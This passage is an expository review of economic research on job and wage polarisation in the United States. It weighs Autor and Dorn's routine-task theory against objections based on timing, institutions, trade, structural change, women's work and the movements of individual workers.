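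A correlation of 0.66 means that the two measures share about 44 per cent of their variation, which leaves enough difference between zones to separate them in principle. But the offshoring measure is weak because it records which jobs could move abroad rather than which ones did. An insurance office whose work could be done abroad may stay where it is for decades, while a factory closes within a year. When a regression includes two related causes, it tends to attribute more of the effect to the one measured more accurately, so a poor measure of offshoring could look unimportant beside the routine share even if offshoring mattered. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that the routine share merely stands in for jobs that can be done at a distance, but much weaker evidence that actual offshoring and imports had little effect.

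### High earners and graduates' hours

Richer households may spend a larger share of their income on restaurant meals, cleaning and childcare. The model assumes they don't, so Autor and Dorn tested this possibility separately. They measured high earners' spending power by the growth of pay near the top of each zone's wage scale, and found that it could not explain the link between routine work and service jobs.

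Pay is an imperfect measure of spending. It leaves out investment income, which matters a good deal among the rich, and the spending of pensioners and tourists. A rise in pay near the top also does not show how many high earners a zone has gained. But the control may be stricter than necessary. In the model, computers raise the pay of managers and professionals, so holding top pay constant can remove part of the effect Autor and Dorn were trying to measure. The routine share still predicted service growth even with this control, which counts in their favour.

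The remaining rival explanation is that when graduates' hourly pay rises, they may work longer and pay other people to do what they used to do at home. Autor and Dorn tested changes in the hours that college graduates worked, and these did not explain the growth of service jobs either.

Hours at work are an indirect measure of the housework families have stopped doing. A lawyer who goes from 45 to 50 hours a week may cook as much as before, but a household changes its habits a lot when a second adult takes a full-time job. The causation could also be reversed, since cheap childcare makes it easier to work long hours. Graduates' hours and service jobs would then rise together even if longer hours had created none of those jobs.

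None of these tests can rule out a cause that affected the whole country evenly, since a comparison between zones would not show it.

### Who moved in

Routine-intensive zones gained highly educated workers, as the model predicts, and also workers with very little education.

Low-skill arrivals looking for work as cleaners and cooks should have held down service wages. Wages rose by 3 log points anyway, which suggests that demand grew by more than the wage figure alone implies. But the arrivals may have taken many of the new service jobs, which weakens the link between the growth in those jobs and displaced clerks and machine operators.

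The inflow of graduates is harder to interpret. In the model, cheap computers cause it. But a city with many clerks in 1980 was often a centre of banking, insurance or administration, and graduates may have come because those industries were growing for other reasons. Their spending would then have created service jobs and raised service pay much as the model predicts, but computers would have played a smaller part.

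## 2013 to 2022: does the change in jobs explain the change in wages?

The number of low-paid jobs can grow without their pay rising, and Autor and Dorn had better evidence for the growth in service jobs than for the growth in service pay. Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz based their main objection on this difference. They had "no strong views" on whether computers had polarised employment, but they disputed that the change in jobs explained the change in wages.

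They treated the theory as a chain of four links:

1. Computers change the tasks that employers need people to do.
2. The change in tasks shifts employment between occupations.
3. Pay rises in the occupations that employers want more of, relative to the others.
4. These changes in occupational pay reshape the wage distribution as a whole.

Earlier research had mostly shown that jobs and wages polarised in the same decade, the 1990s, which left the third and fourth links untested. Mishel and colleagues tested them with the Current Population Survey, which measures hourly wages every year and does it better than the census.

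### Steady change in jobs, abrupt change in wages

Middle-wage occupations' share of employment fell by about 4.5 percentage points per decade after 1979, but it had been falling since the 1950s. Factory and craft jobs shrank faster in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s than in the 1990s. Wage inequality did not rise in the 1950s and 1960s, so a fall in the share of middle-wage jobs does not always widen pay gaps.

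Wages changed much less smoothly than employment. The median woman earned 1.47 times as much as a woman at the 10th percentile in 1979 and 1.91 times as much in 1988, but the gap narrowed in the 1990s. The employment shares of high-, middle- and low-wage occupations showed no similar change in trend. Mishel and colleagues argued that a steady trend in jobs could not have caused such a sharp turn in wages.

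This is a strong argument against the mix of jobs being the only cause, but a weaker one against automation being one of several. Automation might have held down middle wages throughout, while the falling minimum wage pulled the lowest wages down even faster in the 1980s. The 50/10 gap would then have stopped growing because the minimum wage stopped falling, not because of computers.

### Do growing occupations pay more?

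For the third link, Mishel and colleagues compared growth in employment share with growth in pay at each of the 100 skill percentiles. For the fourth, they compared pay growth in the occupations at each percentile with pay growth for individual workers at the same percentile. For each comparison, the table gives the share of the variation in the second quantity that the first explains.

| Comparison | 1979–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2007 |
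|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational employment and occupational pay | 1% | Under 1% | Almost none |
| Occupational pay and overall wages | 11.7% | Under 3% | Under 3% |

Even in the 1990s, the decade that suits the theory best, it fits only the lower half of the wage distribution. Pay grew fastest in the lowest-paid 30 per cent or so of occupations, which could explain why low-paid workers gained. It grew at much the same rate in all higher-paid occupations, while individual wages rose most at the very top. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, pointed out that the highest earners work in many different occupations, so a ranking by occupation spreads out their gains. This accounts for the mismatch, but also means that much of the rise at the top took place within occupations.

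The test of the third link has a weakness, because demand can raise pay even when employment growth and pay growth are only weakly correlated. Suppose employers want more nurses and more cleaners. Nurses take years to train, so their pay rises a lot and their number only a little. Cleaners need little training, so employers can hire many more of them with only a small pay rise. Demand has raised pay in both jobs, but the job that grew more had the smaller pay rise.

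Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran found in German data that changes in who does each job can also hide the relationship. Their result weakens the claim that the third link is missing, but not the more practical point in *Don't Blame the Robots* that counts of jobs by occupation are a poor guide to what is happening to wages.

The mix of jobs can also affect inequality directly. If more people work as managers and cleaners and fewer as clerks, wages spread out even if no occupation's pay changes. To measure this, Mishel and colleagues reweighted the survey to hold age, race, region and marital status constant, then reweighted it again to hold the mix of occupations constant too. The difference between the two results is the mix's contribution to inequality, which the table gives in log points.

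| Wage gap | Period | Total change | Due to the mix of occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 50/10 | 1980s | +25.5 | +2.0 |
| Women, 50/10 | 1990s | −5.5 | +0.7 |
| Women, 50/10 | 2000s | +4.9 | +4.4 |
| Women, 90/50 | 1980s | +10.4 | +0.2 |
| Women, 90/50 | 1990s | +8.0 | +3.4 |
| Men, 90/50 | 1980s | +10.7 | +0.8 |
| Men, 90/50 | 1990s | +8.4 | +1.0 |

The job mix mattered for women at the top in the 1990s and at the bottom in the 2000s, but hardly at all elsewhere. It explains almost none of the turn in women's 50/10 gap between the 1980s and the 1990s, which the theory of routine tasks was meant to explain. Goos and Manning had found that the job mix mattered much more in Britain.

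### Service pay rose before service jobs did

Service pay and service employment both rose from 1980 to 2005, which had suggested growing demand for services, but in the yearly data they rose at different times. Mishel and colleagues found that real service wages rose by 15.2 per cent between 1995 and 2000, when the service share of employment was flat. From 2000 to 2007 the share grew more than it had in the previous 21 years, but real service wages fell by 6.2 per cent.

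From 1979 to 2007, service wages rose by 3.9 per cent and the median wage by 7.8 per cent. Service workers gained on machine operators, as Autor and Dorn reported, but not on the median worker.

The two sides disagree about service employment in the 1990s. *Don't Blame the Robots* suggests that a change in occupation codes could account for all the growth in Autor and Dorn's census figures. They disagree less about the following years, when service pay was almost flat even in Autor and Dorn's data. If rising demand had been the main force in those years, pay should have risen too.

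### Policy and institutions

Mishel and colleagues instead attributed the jump in service wages to persistently low unemployment in the late 1990s and a 20 per cent increase in the federal minimum wage in 1996 and 1997. Both would raise pay for the lowest-paid workers whether or not households wanted more cleaning and restaurant meals.

They similarly attributed the wider rise in inequality to a lower real minimum wage, weaker unions, high unemployment, the deregulation of industries and globalisation. They accepted that technology had transformed jobs and raised the demand for educated workers, but in their view the supply of such workers had grown about as fast since 1979. Their evidence was that productivity in the whole economy rose by 59 per cent between 1979 and 2007 and even graduates' pay did not keep up, which is hard to explain if skilled workers were scarce.

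A minimum wage holds up pay near the bottom, so the 50/10 gap widens when its real value falls. Unions mostly raised pay in the middle, so their decline should widen the 90/50 gap. High unemployment hurts low-paid workers most, because employers can replace them easily. Together these forces can explain changes at different times and in different halves of the wage distribution, which a single steady trend in technology cannot.

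The size of each effect is less certain. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011), in *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, attributed between a fifth and a third of the growth in inequality to the decline of unions. Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith (2016), in *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to US Wage Inequality over Three Decades*, found that the minimum wage reduces inequality at the bottom, but by much less than earlier estimates. They concluded that most of the rise in lower-half inequality after 1980 had other causes. *Don't Blame the Robots* bases its case for institutions mainly on timing and does not estimate how much each one contributed.

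Mishel and Josh Bivens later added evidence that automation had slowed, in the Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*. Business investment in software grew by 16.3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2002, by 6.5 per cent from 2002 to 2007 and by 4.2 per cent from 2007 to 2016. Growth in labour productivity fell from 3.3 per cent a year in the first of these periods to 1.3 per cent in the last. Yet the wage gap between the 95th percentile and the median grew by 1.00 log point a year after 2000, up from 0.76 before.

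If automation were the main cause of inequality at the top, the gap should have grown more slowly as automation slowed. But investment and productivity measure only indirectly how many tasks machines take over. A firm that replaces a worker costing $20 an hour with a machine costing $19 has automated the whole job but raised its productivity very little.

### Autor's revision

Autor wrote the 2014 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference at Jackson Hole. He still thought that computers had polarised employment, but he no longer expected wages to polarise too in most circumstances. He noted that the 2013 result on service pay came mainly from the 1990s, when employers were competing hard for workers.

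In the new version, the effect of automation on a group's pay depends on whether computers make the group's own work more productive, whether customers want more of that work as it improves or gets cheaper, and whether other people find it hard to enter the job. Doctors, lawyers and managers meet all three conditions. They use large amounts of information, which computers have made cheap. Spending on medicine, for example, has grown as doctors have become able to treat more illnesses. Many of these professions also require five to ten years of training.

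Cooks, cleaners and security guards meet none of the three. A computer can add up a restaurant bill, but it does little to help with the cooking. People spend more on services as they get richer, but they do not buy much more when services get cheaper. Most importantly, almost anyone can start work in these jobs with little training, including people who have just lost a job in an office or factory.

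To see how much ease of entry matters, suppose employers want 10 per cent more service workers at the current wage, and each 1 per cent rise in the wage reduces the number they want by 0.5 per cent.

| How workers respond | Service wage | Service employment |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 per cent higher wage attracts 0.5 per cent more workers | +10% | +5% |
| A 1 per cent higher wage attracts 4.5 per cent more workers | +2% | +9% |
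| As in the second row, and displaced workers add 15 per cent to the number seeking service jobs at any wage | −1% | +10.5% |

Demand rises by the same amount in all three cases. In the last one, service jobs grow fastest and service pay falls, as happened between 2000 and 2007. Autor had a "strong hunch" that as middle-paid jobs disappeared in a weak economy, people who would once have taken them competed for service work instead.

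The revision brings the two sides closer, since both now explain the rise in service pay in the late 1990s partly by a tight labour market. Autor also listed trade, weaker unions, the minimum wage and tax policy among the other important causes of changes in jobs and wages, and said it was hard to isolate the effect of any one. He didn't accept the claim that low-wage service jobs had started to grow only in the 2000s, and thought the adjusted figures behind it looked anomalous.

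However, his own employment figures support part of the objection. He correlated the changes in the employment shares of ten broad occupation groups from one period to the next. The correlation was 0.64 between the 1980s and the 1990s, 0.67 between the 1990s and 1999–2007, and 0.80 between 1999–2007 and 2007–2012. The mix of jobs kept shifting in much the same direction for over 30 years, while wages at the bottom fell behind, caught up and fell behind again.

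The theory also became harder to test. It allows service pay to rise or fall, depending on whether demand or the inflow of displaced workers is stronger, so wage data alone cannot refute it. Lisa Lynch, in a commentary on *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, found the argument "thoughtful and compelling" but thought it less clear how job polarisation would affect future wages. Autor's journal version, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), keeps the argument about easy entry. It also predicts that employment polarisation will not continue indefinitely, because many middle-skill jobs combine routine tasks with others that need judgement or personal contact.

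### Falling demand at the top

Growth in the best-paid occupations also slowed sharply after 2000. The top fifth of occupations gained no share of employment between 1999 and 2007. In a 2015 version of the conference paper, which EPI quotes, Autor wrote that the U-shape "came increasingly to resemble a downward ramp". Computers were still getting cheaper, so on his theory demand for abstract work should have kept growing. He described the slowdown as unexplained.

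Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand offered an explanation in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2013). They argued that demand for cognitive work, such as analysis and management, rose until about 2000 and then fell. They reasoned that this work builds something that lasts. A firm that installs 20 new computer systems a year might need 20 analysts to design them. Once it has the 100 systems it wants, it needs only 10 analysts to design replacements for the tenth that wear out each year. Demand for analysts can therefore halve even though the firm uses more technology than ever.

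Meanwhile the number of graduates kept growing. Beaudry, Green and Sand found that graduates moved down the job ladder into work that less educated people used to do, which pushed those people further down and some of them out of the labour force. Low-paid jobs become crowded in this account, as they do in Autor's, but the crowding starts with graduates at the top rather than with displaced clerks and machine operators in the middle.

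Graduates' pay fits this account fairly well. EPI reports that the real wages of college graduates did not rise between 2000 and 2014, and that many young graduates took jobs that did not require a degree. But demand for graduates relative to other workers kept growing between 1999 and 2017, at a little over half its rate in the previous 20 years, according to estimates by Autor, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz that EPI cites. The year 2000 was also the peak of a technology boom, so any comparison that starts there will make the following years look weak.

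Kim and Lee (2024), in *Semi-Nonparametric Models of Multidimensional Matching*, found large technological progress in favour of cognitive skill between 1990 and 2010. In their model, workers differ in cognitive and manual ability, jobs differ in how much of each they need, and the market assigns workers to jobs in the way that maximises total output. An earlier version of the model, which restricted wages to a quadratic function of skill, could not reproduce wage polarisation. When Kim and Lee removed the restriction, the model fitted the faster wage growth at the top and bottom much better.

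Their result shows that technology could have polarised wages through the way workers and jobs match, without any special growth in demand for services. It does not settle the argument about 2000, because a comparison of 1990 with 2010 cannot show whether demand rose and then fell in between. The model also has no minimum wage or unions, so it may attribute some of their effects to technology.

### Following groups of workers instead of occupations

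Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave the strongest reply to the objection in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They asked whether the kinds of people who used to do work that was later automated had fallen behind in pay, whatever jobs they now did, rather than whether shrinking occupations paid less.

Suppose robots take over most welding in a car factory, and many of the welders become security guards. Average pay among the remaining welders may rise because the most skilled stayed, while guards' pay may barely change. Automation would then seem to have done little to wages in data on occupations, even though wages had fallen for men without a college education, who used to do most of the welding, relative to other groups. The weak relationship between employment and pay across occupations is therefore not evidence against automation as an explanation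 for the change in wages, because the theory no longer depends on that relationship.

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were born abroad. They calculated each group's task displacement, meaning roughly the share of its work that it lost to machines:

task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (group's relative specialisation in routine jobs there) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share caused by automation)

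An industry's labour share is the part of its value added that goes to workers. It falls when machines do work that people used to do. A group's relative specialisation is the routine share of its pay in an industry divided by the routine share of all pay in that industry.

Suppose automation cuts the labour share in car-making by 20 per cent and changes nothing elsewhere. One group earns half its pay in car-making and is 1.5 times as specialised in routine jobs there as the average worker. Its task displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 20, or 15 per cent. Another group earns a tenth of its pay in car-making, mostly in management, and is half as specialised in routine jobs there as the average worker. Its task displacement is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20, or 1 per cent.

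The labour share can fall for reasons other than automation, such as greater market power, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also used a narrower measure. It counts only the part of the fall they could predict from an industry's use of robots, specialised machinery and software.

Groups of workers with more task displacement had slower wage growth between 1980 and 2016, and this relationship remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for market power, the decline of unions and other kinds of investment. They concluded that 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure came from the relative wage losses of groups that specialised in routine work in rapidly automating industries.

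Comparing groups shows only relative losses, so they also used a model to estimate the total effect. The model includes ripple effects, in which displaced workers compete with other groups and lower those groups' pay too. It also implies that automation can change relative wages a lot while raising productivity only modestly. This answers part of the later argument from slow productivity growth, but not the argument that investment in software and equipment had also slowed.

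*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates relative wage trends by occupation, correcting for who works in each one. It uses a language model's ratings of how exposed each occupation is to automation. The effects of exposure on wages were nearly identical for men and women, and changes in the return to education explained about a quarter of them.

### Which objections survive

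The 50 to 70 per cent refers to differences in average pay between the 500 groups, not to wage inequality as a whole. Two men of the same age, race and education can earn very different amounts, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate does not explain why that difference has grown. According to EPI, about 60 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality was among people with the same level of education. Acemoglu and Restrepo's groups are narrower, so they capture some of this rise, but a large part remains within the groups. Their measure also does not address the very rapid growth in pay among the top 1 per cent.

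The analysis also does not fully separate the effects of automation from those of institutions. Unions were strong in many of the manufacturing industries that bought robots and machinery. If employers there gained bargaining power, the labour share and production workers' pay would fall, much as they would if machines had taken over those workers' tasks. Controlling for union decline reduces this problem, but the control includes only what the data record about unions. The two causes can also work together, since high union wages give firms more reason to automate, and the threat of automation makes it harder for unions to ask for more.

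The objection about timing still largely holds. Comparing 1980 with 2016 can show which groups' wages fell behind over those 36 years, but it does not explain why the 50/10 gap widened quickly until the late 1980s and then stopped widening. The minimum wage and unemployment explain that change more directly.

The new evidence gives the least support to Autor and Dorn's claim that demand for services raised pay at the bottom, because task displacement measures what routine workers lost. A cleaner with no routine tasks to lose may do better relative to a former machine operator, but still see no rise in pay if the machine operator is now looking for cleaning work.

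## 2015 to 2020: trade, sectors, women's work and the fate of routine workers

In the 2013 model, cheaper computers are the only cause of polarisation, and workers who leave routine jobs always go into services. Later studies examined three other causes: imports from China, the long shift of jobs out of manufacturing, and changes in women's paid work. Other economists followed routine workers over time to see where they went.

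### Imports from China

Autor and Dorn's 2013 test of offshoring measured only which jobs could move abroad. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2015) used actual imports instead. Chinese goods rose from under 0.2 per cent of American spending on goods in 1987 to 4.8 per cent in 2007, and some places faced far more of this competition than others.

For each of the 722 commuting zones, they calculated

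rise in imports per worker = sum over industries of (zone's share of the industry's US employment × rise in US imports from China in that industry) / all workers in the zone

If furniture imports rise by $1 billion and a zone with 20,000 workers has 2 per cent of the country's furniture jobs, the formula assigns the zone $20 million of those imports, or $1,000 per worker. By this measure, exposure in Providence, Rhode Island, an old manufacturing centre, grew by $2,330 per worker from 1991 to 2000 and by $3,490 from 2000 to 2007. In New Orleans it grew by only $170 and $490 over the same periods.

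Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture in general, which helps domestic factories too. To remove this influence, Autor, Dorn and Hanson predicted each zone's imports from the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. To measure exposure to computers, they kept the routine employment share and the instrument based on 1950 industries. They estimated the effects of imports and routine work together for 1990 to 2007.

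The zones that faced the most imports mostly differed from those with the most routine jobs. Makers of furniture, toys, clothing and shoes clustered in states such as Tennessee, Mississippi and North Carolina. Routine jobs were common around the Great Lakes and in the Southeast, but also in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. Weighted by population, the correlation between import exposure and the routine share of jobs was almost zero. Chinese imports are therefore unlikely to explain why the routine share predicted the growth of service jobs, even after 2000, when those imports grew fastest.

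The table shows the estimated effects on the share of people aged 16 to 64 in each situation, in percentage points per decade. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant. The manual group here includes mechanics, craft workers and farm workers as well as service workers.

| Share of people aged 16 to 64 | $1,000 more imports per worker | Routine share 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| In work | −0.83 | (−0.21) |
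| Unemployed | +0.19 | (−0.01) |
| Not in the labour force | +0.65 | (+0.21) |
| In abstract jobs | (−0.14) | (+0.15) |
| In routine jobs | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| In manual jobs | −0.22 | (+0.01) |

Imports reduced total employment, and most of the people affected left the labour force instead of looking for other work. Noncollege workers lost more than twice as much employment as people with some college education. Production workers held only about half of the manufacturing jobs that were lost, and managers, professionals, technicians and clerks held nearly all the rest.

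Where the routine share was higher, routine jobs declined but total employment did not fall significantly. Autor and colleagues concluded that computers had changed the mix of jobs without reducing their number. The evidence that computers did not reduce the number of jobs is weak. The estimate implies that the employment rate was about 0.8 percentage points lower in a zone at the 75th percentile of routine work than in one at the 25th. The equivalent figure for imports is 0.9. The two estimates differ mainly in precision, since the one for routine work is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of 1.

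The trade measure counts goods that actually arrived, while the routine share counts jobs that computers might be able to do. The routine share is therefore a noisier guide to what happened in a zone, which could make the effect of computers look smaller than it was.

Women did worse than average. Their employment rate fell by 1.8 percentage points more per decade in commuting zones at the 75th percentile of routine work than in those at the 25th. Men's losses in routine jobs were accompanied by gains in abstract jobs, but women's were not.

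The 2013 model implies that manual work should have grown most where routine work was common, so the figure of +0.01 for manual jobs fits it poorly. There was a sign of growth only among people aged 40 and over, and it was barely significant. But the 2013 result was for the share of noncollege workers' hours spent in service occupations, which can rise even if the number of service jobs does not.

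Autor and colleagues also estimated the effects of computers separately for each sector and decade, starting with the 1980s. The table shows the effect of a routine share 1 percentage point higher within the sector, again as a percentage of people aged 16 to 64.

| Type of job | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine production jobs in manufacturing | −0.094 | −0.068 | (+0.017) |
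| Routine jobs outside manufacturing | −0.077 | −0.183 | −0.282 |
| Manual jobs outside manufacturing | +0.068 | +0.108 | (+0.057) |

On these figures, computers replaced factory workers mainly in the 1980s and 1990s and office workers increasingly after that. Manual jobs outside manufacturing grew faster in routine-intensive zones in the 1980s and 1990s, as the 2013 model predicts. The later decline of office work might explain why Autor and Dorn found their largest effect on service jobs after 2000, but the estimate for manual jobs in those years is too imprecise to confirm this.

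### The shift out of manufacturing

Bárány and Siegel (2017), in *Job Polarization and Structural Change*, argued that polarisation in the United States began long before cheap computers. They found that middle-wage workers had been losing ground in employment and average pay to both higher-paid and lower-paid workers since the 1950s. In a 2018 review of their research, *Job polarization, structural transformation and biased technological change*, they reported the same pattern across broad sectors since at least the 1960s, with employment and pay growing more slowly in manufacturing than in either low-skilled or high-skilled services.

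Their explanation extends Baumol's. Suppose an economy has 90 workers, 30 in each of the three sectors, and people always buy the three kinds of output in the same proportions. If output per worker doubles in manufacturing and stays the same elsewhere, the economy ends up with 18 workers in manufacturing and 36 in each of the two service sectors. Manufacturing pays middling wages, so employment has polarised without any change in how offices work.

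Baumol assumed that everyone earns the same wage, but Bárány and Siegel let workers choose a sector according to what they are good at. People who are better suited to factory work move only if services pay more relative to manufacturing, so relative wages polarise too. Bárány and Siegel report that their model closely matches changes in both employment and relative wages over 50 years. This mechanism could therefore have produced the pattern, but other mechanisms might match it as well.

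Bárány and Siegel's theory competes only partly with the routine-task account, because machines that replace routine workers are one reason manufacturing becomes more productive. If they were the main reason, the theory would include the routine-task account, and factory automation would affect the rest of the economy through the shift to services. Autor and Dorn's model works similarly, except that its "goods" sector also includes offices.

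But a shift between sectors can't explain changes within a sector, such as an insurer replacing clerks with software. Routine jobs also declined outside manufacturing, most steeply in zones that had more of them, and that decline requires an explanation like Autor and Dorn's. Bárány and Siegel accept that computers played a role and say only that replacing routine work with information technology is "not the sole driving force".

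Their theory does better for the years before 1980, when the share of middle-paid jobs was already shrinking and few workplaces had computers. It is less helpful on low-paid service occupations, because a gradual move out of manufacturing does not explain why these occupations' share of hours grew only after 1980.

### Women's work and the demand for services

In Autor and Dorn's model, people cannot do their own cooking and cleaning, but Cerina, Moro and Rendall (2021) argued in *The Role of Gender in Employment Polarization* that changes in who did the housework were central to polarisation. They found that women accounted for most of the polarisation of American employment between 1980 and 2017. In an earlier version (2017), with data ending in 2008, women's employment shares rose at the top and bottom of the skill ranking, while men's fell by similar amounts all along it.

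This contrast arises partly because men's and women's shares add up to 100 per cent, so when women do more of the country's paid work, men's shares must fall on average. That does not explain why women's gains came at the two ends.

Cerina and colleagues linked job growth at the top and bottom of the pay scale through household spending. When skilled work pays more, a highly skilled woman gives up more earnings for each hour of housework. She does more paid work and less housework, and her household buys more meals, cleaning and childcare, provided mostly by people in low-paid jobs. As evidence, Cerina and colleagues showed that low-paid employment grew in industries whose services replace work done at home.

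Cerina and colleagues then used a model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the large rise in the pay premium of highly skilled women. Employment would have polarised much less, and the lowest-paid jobs would have lost share instead of gaining it. This result depends on how readily the model's households replace housework with bought services. It shows that the effect could have been large enough to matter, but it is not direct evidence of what households did.

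Women's entry into paid work cannot by itself explain the timing of polarisation. Rendall (2022) points out that women had joined the labour force at a nearly constant rate since the Second World War, with no marked change around 1980. The trends in the pay and education gaps between men and women did change then, which fits an explanation based on skilled women's earnings better than one based on the number of women at work.

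Autor and Dorn had found that graduates' working hours did not explain why service jobs grew fastest in routine-intensive zones, but because they compared zones with one another, they could not detect a nationwide rise in demand for services. Computers may also have contributed to such a rise, if they were one reason skilled work paid more.

### Who left routine jobs, and what happened to those who stayed

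The census data behind the 2013 paper cannot show whether a cleaner used to be a clerk. Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviews the same American families repeatedly. The 2011 version of his paper uses data from 1976 to 2007.

Cortes found that the jobs routine workers moved into depended strongly on their ability. Those who moved up into abstract jobs came from the top of the routine wage distribution, and those who moved into manual jobs came from the bottom, as Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Anatomy of Polarization*.

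Autor and Dorn's model predicts the moves from the bottom but does not allow for those from the top, because its low-skill workers cannot do abstract work. Scotese's *Where Have All the (Boomer) Routine Workers Gone?* (2026) follows a cohort of Americans without college degrees who left the jobs most at risk of automation. In an earlier version, Scotese argued that economists had largely overlooked such workers' ability to enter abstract occupations.

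Autor and Dorn suggested that average clerical pay rose because the least skilled clerks left. If many of the best clerks also left, for jobs in management or technical work, that lowered the average. Autor and Dorn's explanation works only if the departure of the least skilled had the larger effect.

Cortes also found that the wage premium for routine occupations fell significantly, and that workers who left these occupations had faster wage growth in the long run than those who stayed. *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (Cortes, 2019) reports that this was true even of men who moved to lower-skill manual jobs.

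This does not show that routine workers would have gained by becoming cleaners. Wages can grow quickly after a large initial cut and still end up lower than before. People also tend to change jobs when they have a good offer, so those who left may have had better prospects than those who stayed. But if the pay for routine skill was falling, we would expect slower wage growth among those who stayed.

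Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, uses Swedish evidence to help explain why some people stayed in routine work. The paper measures how much each worker would lose by moving to their best alternative occupation. Generalists, who had little to lose, were much more likely to leave routine work, and their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar people who had started in other jobs. Routine specialists mostly stayed and had slower wage growth. The average loss across all routine workers therefore understates the loss for people whose skills were hard to use elsewhere.

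### The price of routine skill

Böhm (2020) estimated that pay for a unit of routine skill fell relative to pay for manual and abstract skill. To measure the effect on wage inequality, Böhm applied these changes to workers of the 1980s. The predicted changes in the wage distribution matched the actual ones reasonably well in the upper half, but did not reproduce the lowest earners' gains relative to middle earners.

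This is surprising because low-paid occupations had gained so much in relative terms. The explanation is that people can change places in the wage distribution. Suppose a cleaner earns $8 an hour and a machine operator $9. If the cleaner's pay rises to $10 and the operator's stays at $9, the cleaner has gained $2, but the lower and higher of the two wages have each risen by only $1. The price of manual skill can therefore rise without much narrowing the gap between the bottom and the middle.

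This result supports Autor and Dorn on the relative pay of different kinds of work, but also Mishel and colleagues' doubts that such changes explain the whole wage distribution. Something other than the price of skill must account for much of the narrowing at the bottom.

Economists also disagree about how skill prices changed. Suvorova, in *Occupational Human Capital*, did not find the predicted fall in the price of routine skill relative to manual skill. Economists cannot observe skill prices directly, so their estimates depend on how they separate changes in price from changes in workers' skills.

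### Fewer people entered routine work

If workers moved directly from offices and factories into service jobs, routine work should have declined mainly because people left it. An occupation can also shrink because employers stop replacing people who retire or move on.

In *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2016), Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu used the Current Population Survey to find out which groups had stopped doing routine work. The share of all Americans aged 20 to 64, working or not, who held routine jobs fell from 40.5 per cent in 1979 to 31.2 per cent in 2014. They divided the population into 24 groups by age, sex and education. About a third of the fall came from changes in the size of these groups, mainly because fewer people had little education. The rest came largely from people of the same age, sex and education becoming less likely to do routine work.

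The decline was concentrated in a few groups. Men who had not finished high school and men under 50 with only a high school diploma together accounted for 94 per cent of the fall in routine physical work. In routine office and sales work, women under 50 with a high school diploma or some college accounted for most of the change. The table shows where people in some of these groups were instead, as changes in the percentage of each group.

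| Group | Period | Routine jobs | Low-paid manual jobs | Abstract jobs | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 20–29, high school diploma | 1979–2014 | −21.1 | +7.8 | −3.8 | +17.2 |
| Men aged 30–49, high school diploma | 1979–2014 | −10.1 | +5.3 | −8.4 | +13.1 |
| Women aged 20–29, high school diploma | 1989–2014 | −14.3 | +7.1 | −2.6 | +9.8 |
| Women aged 20–29, some college | 1989–2014 | −13.5 | +9.9 | −4.4 | +8.0 |

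All four groups became more likely to do low-paid manual work, which fits Autor and Dorn's account. But among the men, the share not working rose more than twice as much as the share in manual work. The 2013 model assumes that everyone works, so it treats all of these people as available for jobs such as cleaning and cooking.

Between 1979 and 2014, the share of the population in low-paid manual jobs rose by 3.9 percentage points. Cortes and colleagues calculated that it would have risen by only 0.9 points if the groups most responsible for the decline of routine work had kept their 1979 working patterns. The calculation shows that the decline of routine work and the growth of low-paid manual work involved the same kinds of people, but it doesn't show that one caused the other.

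It also does not show that individuals moved from one job to the other. The men in their twenties in 2014 had not been born in 1979, and many may never have had a routine job to lose. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2014), Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues studied people's moves between jobs, unemployment and inactivity, and found that changes in young people's behaviour mattered most. In a summary of the research, *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs* (2014), they reported that fewer people were moving into routine jobs, while the flow out had not risen.

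They also found that routine office workers, often educated women, were moving into better jobs. In the table, however, women with some college became less likely to do abstract work. Both findings can be true if women who already had office jobs moved up from them, while younger women with similar schooling could no longer get those jobs.

Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for France, using records of about 1.9 million workers from 1984 to 2021. Before 1994, movement into and out of employment added 0.25 percentage points a year to the routine share. After 1994, it subtracted about 0.1 points a year, mainly because far fewer people took routine office jobs. In both periods, moves from routine to abstract jobs exceeded moves in the opposite direction by about half a percentage point a year. Low-paid manual work lost more workers to other occupations than it gained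 from them, but it grew by taking in people who had not been employed.

The French economists consider this inconsistent with the idea that computers pushed routine workers down into manual jobs. Their evidence against a large direct move is strong, but a displaced clerk could still have become a cleaner after a full year out of work, which would count as one exit from employment and one new entry. It seems unlikely that many did, since routine workers' exits from employment also became less common after 1994. France also has different labour laws and wage-setting from the United States, although the American data support the same conclusion about entry.

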